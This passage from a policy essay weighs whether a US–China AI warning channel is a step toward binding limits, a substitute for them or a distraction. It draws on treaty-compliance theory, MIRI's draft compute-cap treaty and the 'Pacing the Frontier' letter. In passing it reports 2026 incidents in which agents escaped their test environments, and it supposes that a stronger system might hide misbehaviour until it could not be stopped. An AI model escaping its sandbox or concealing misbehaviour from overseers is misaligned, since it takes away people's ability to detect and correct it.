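The last possibility is the main concern of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in every field) likely to cause human extinction. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that states must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because developers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They also doubt that better defences would be enough. Software may eventually be secure against AI attacks,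 but they expect a period in which AI can attack systems that are not yet secure.

Defenders of warning systems can reply that near-miss reports arrive before a catastrophe. The breakouts of 2026, for example, did limited damage but showed that agents could leave their test environments, which gave every developer a reason to check its own tests. This reply works only if smaller, visible failures come before serious ones. That seems plausible for today's agents, but a more capable system might hide its misbehaviour until no one could stop it.

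The objection is therefore an argument for closer monitoring and faster notices in the case of lasting intrusions and repeatable attacks, and for safeguards or limits before the project starts in the case of sudden, irreversible loss of control. But even a strong treaty would have trouble responding in time. Under MIRI's draft, a state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and his co-authors think even five may be too slow.

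### Do states promise only what they would do anyway?

States keep most of their treaties, although they rarely punish each other for breaking them. In the 1990s, a group of scholars that included Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that punishment is mostly unnecessary. They argued that when states do break treaties, the usual reasons are vague wording, a lack of means to comply or changed circumstances. They recommended settling disputes by discussion, helping states that are struggling and making everyone's behaviour easier to see. Their critics call them the managerial school.

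Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high, but not that punishment is therefore unnecessary, because governments can avoid breaking treaties by signing easy ones. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts about the same number of mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces.

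Downs and his co-authors look at a treaty's *depth*, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating. If one cheats, the other can respond by abandoning the treaty for some time. The threat of two periods without the treaty is enough to support a tariff cut of 5%. But even the threat of abandoning it for ever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

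Several historical cases suggest that agreements requiring larger changes in behavior need stronger enforcement. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 let the two superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, much as they had already planned. The great powers violated the more ambitious Washington naval treaty of the 1920s many times. When governments made world trade rules more demanding in the 1990s, they also removed the losing party's power to block a ruling.

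Oil pollution from tankers is another case that partly supports the managerial school. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as the rules allowed. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check, and compliance became almost perfect, which supports the argument for making behaviour visible. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, so Downs and colleagues credit the penalty as well.

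Arms control is harder for their theory to explain. Treaties at the end of the Cold War eliminated a class of missiles and cut strategic warheads by about 40%, though they had no provisions for punishment. Downs and his co-authors discount these cuts because the Soviet system that built the weapons was collapsing. That may be right, but if every deep treaty without punishment is taken as proof that the parties' interests had changed, no treaty could refute the theory. They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

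The depth of a duty to warn about AI incidents is the number of warnings that governments would not have sent without it. Suppose ten incidents a year affect another country and governments already report four of them. If an agreement with a narrow trigger covers only those four and one other, and governments report all five, compliance is 100% but the agreement has produced only one extra warning. If a broader agreement covers all ten and governments report seven, compliance falls to 70% but the agreement has produced three extra warnings.

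Some parts of an incident channel are useful without requiring deep cooperation. No government gains by giving a false telephone number or mistranslating a form, so governments will keep their promises on these matters without threats. But Downs and his co-authors are probably right that goodwill is not enough to make a government report an embarrassing incident that nobody else has discovered. The United States has so far avoided a commitment to this kind of reporting even at home. The voluntary accord that the White House signed with AI companies in September 2026 neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets reporting deadlines, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

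### Does a first step help or hinder the next?

A modest agreement can also do harm. A president who has just announced a hotline may find it easier to reject calls for regulation. Developers may run riskier tests if they expect other countries to help clean up afterwards. If the agreement reduced the damage from each incident by 20%, a 25% rise in the number of incidents would cancel the benefit.

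The effect on the chance of a stronger agreement could matter even more. Suppose a warning channel prevents $2 billion of damage a year and a treaty with binding limits would prevent $100 billion. The channel is worth having unless it lowers the chance of the treaty by more than two percentage points. Nobody can estimate political chances that precisely, so both sides of the debate argue from history.

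Supporters of small steps often cite the negotiations to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to cooperate on research and share information. They had tried and failed to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that scientists suspected of destroying ozone, so the Vienna Convention required no cuts. But the conference asked the UN's environment programme to continue negotiations, aiming for a protocol in 1987.

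Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, backed international limits. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. In 1990 the members replaced the cut with a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries comply.

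The Vienna Convention's contribution is uncertain. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica would have alarmed governments anyway, but because of the convention they already had a negotiation under way and a date to aim for. The effect of the Montreal Protocol is also disputed. Downs and his co-authors cite economists who concluded that it mostly formalized cuts that polluters were ready to make, and they note that most of the reductions came before ratification. This criticism applies more to the early protocol than to the later phase-out, which combined payments with trade restrictions and so fits their view that deeper agreements need incentives.

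The Mediterranean Plan, which was meant to get coastal states to protect their shared sea, shows how a first step can fail. The states reached consensus by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping, and they gave nobody the power to enforce the few targets that remained. Downs and his co-authors call the result an embarrassing failure because pollution increased and fishermen widely ignored a European ban on long drift nets. The 2024 Geneva talks on AI also led to no second round under Biden.

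The Mediterranean states might have done no better without the plan, so these cases do not show that weak agreements prevent stronger ones. But the cases do suggest that a first step is more useful when it commits governments to negotiate something specific next, and when new evidence or cheaper alternatives can change their interests. CFC producers could sell substitutes, but AI developers have no comparable substitute for more capable models, so even an alarming discovery might change their interests less. The United States and China have set dates for further talks but have not promised to negotiate limits.

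Whether a warning channel would encourage developers to run riskier tests is harder to assess, because there is no record yet of how they behave when one exists. Governments could reduce the temptation by making developers pay for the damage even if they report promptly, and being lenient only about the additional fine.

### What advocates of binding limits want

A government can learn from a warning that a project has gone wrong, but the warning does not make the next developer more careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem in its title. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to slow down alone.

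In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 people eventually signed. The signatories fear that AI systems will increasingly build their own successors and that progress will become too fast for people to understand or control. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes them as saying that society may need "the option to buy time". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would require, but they do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A warning system cannot provide the option to buy time. Washington and Beijing could learn from it that several developers were losing control, but neither would have an agreed way to slow them all down.

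The letter has won some political support. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, a statement from his congressional office, Gottheimer (2026) endorses it and calls for mandatory rules. In September, lawmakers urged the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, in a text published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They did not want to wait for governments, which they expected to move more slowly than the technology.

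Others want a prohibition. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of a worldwide moratorium, partly modelled on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed a statement in 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely, and strong public support.

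MIRI's draft is the most detailed of these proposals. It measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building. People could keep using existing models.

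The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years and 3.7 × 10²³ after three. A limit on computing power alone would therefore stop blocking that model in just over two years.

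A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement, and other countries would join. Scher and his co-authors estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else might catch up in a couple of years if both countries did. A member that caught another state or group developing superintelligence could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. The halt could last for decades.

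This would be a very deep agreement in the sense Downs and his co-authors use, so it would need severe punishments. The draft includes them, but a threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China is hard to believe, since both have nuclear weapons. Scher and his co-authors mention alternatives, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but neither country is likely to accept one soon. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement, that it would give up the American lead and that inspections could leak secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, or that a secret project would escape detection, could reasonably reject the agreement.

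MIRI's researchers recommend setting up AI hotlines now, and their illustrative path to the treaty includes secure links and advance notice of large training runs before any limits. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a different order to the UN Security Council in September. He would begin with narrow bans, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and finally build a global alert system. A narrow ban might be easy to sign, but contact lists need no verification, so there is little reason to leave them until last.

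### Why some oppose even limited cooperation

American opponents of a slowdown argue that China would take advantage of it. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Trump has often said, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Other critics say that China would negotiate in bad faith and that nobody could monitor or enforce its promises.

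These arguments are strongest against a pause. A notice about a runaway agent does not slow the country that sends it, and a carefully written one reveals little. Bessent himself seems to draw this distinction, since in November he defended the dialogue and the warning channel as a way to combine competition with responsible leadership, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

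Talks can still leave one side worse off if the other demands something in return. Roytburg reports that looser controls on chip exports were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. If Washington relaxed those controls to keep the channel open, it could give up part of its lead for a channel that China also needs. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) therefore argues that governments should not trade chip access or tariff cuts for safety promises. Thorbecke considers trust unrealistic and wants each side to see enough of the other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse to be reckless.

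Beijing has the opposite fear, that the United States will use safety to hold China back. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, set out two conditions: the two countries should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and any rules should demonstrably apply to American companies too. In July, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned against using safety measures to deny countries technology.

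This objection has substance because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. An equal halt would also keep the trailing country in second place. But China has its own reasons to worry about runaway AI. Monthly Chinese publications on frontier safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures Thorbecke cites from the research group Concordia AI. The Center for American Progress paper suggests that the Communist Party may fear a reckless American laboratory more than its own companies, since a rogue system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule.

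The paper asks for both incident talks and talks on pacing. Its five proposals for the September meeting were:

1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
2. a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require steps to slow development
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI
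5. a joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control

The summit produced a promise of a channel and a date for more talks, but no agreed definition of a threat. Such a definition could be especially useful because officials could use it to decide both when to send a warning and when to discuss a slowdown. It would also meet the first of the Chinese conditions.

The proposal on research is more questionable. The Center for American Progress paper recommends publishing methods of controlling AI even if China does not, arguing that they bring no lasting competitive advantage. That may be true of a technique for detecting a disobedient agent, but less so of methods such as training on human feedback, which also make a model more useful.

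The paper argues that serious talks have little downside, but that holds only if neither side has to make concessions on trade or chips to get them. ABC News quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. On that view, the red phone is achievable now and pacing is not. The paper responds that governments can discuss how they would slow development without agreeing to do so yet.

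### A step, a substitute or a distraction

The same hotline could play any of three roles, depending on the danger and on what governments do next.

| Role | When limited cooperation plays it | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A step towards more | Warnings reveal dangers that change governments' interests, and officials have agreed what to negotiate next | Reports lead to new safeguards, a wider trigger or tests of ways to verify limits |
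| A substitute | Most harm is slow enough to contain, or stronger rules would cost more than they save | Victims receive warnings in time, and the number and severity of incidents fall |
| A distraction | The main danger is sudden and irreversible, or leaders use the channel as a reason to reject other safeguards | Meetings continue while developers take greater risks and governments learn little about them |

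The Incidents at Sea Agreement was a reasonable substitute for limits on the US and Soviet navies, because captains who follow clear rules can usually avoid a collision. A warning channel could likewise be enough for AI agents that break into foreign networks, but not for a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. People who expect only break-ins can accept limited cooperation as the final goal, while those who expect such a superintelligence should support cooperation only alongside work on limits to AI.

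The two governments could begin that work without waiting for a treaty. They could test ways of checking how a data centre uses its chips, or give each other advance notice of unusually large training runs. Either step would reveal more than an incident report does, so it would be harder to accept, but a refusal would at least show what the obstacle is.

Spending is another sign of how serious a government is. Delo puts the annual budget of CAISSI, the main American centre for testing AI, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. A larger budget and compulsory reporting would help the United States send useful warnings and prepare it for stricter rules. If the United States provides neither after the Super Intelligence Force makes its recommendations in February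 2027, the warning channel will depend on what companies choose to disclose.
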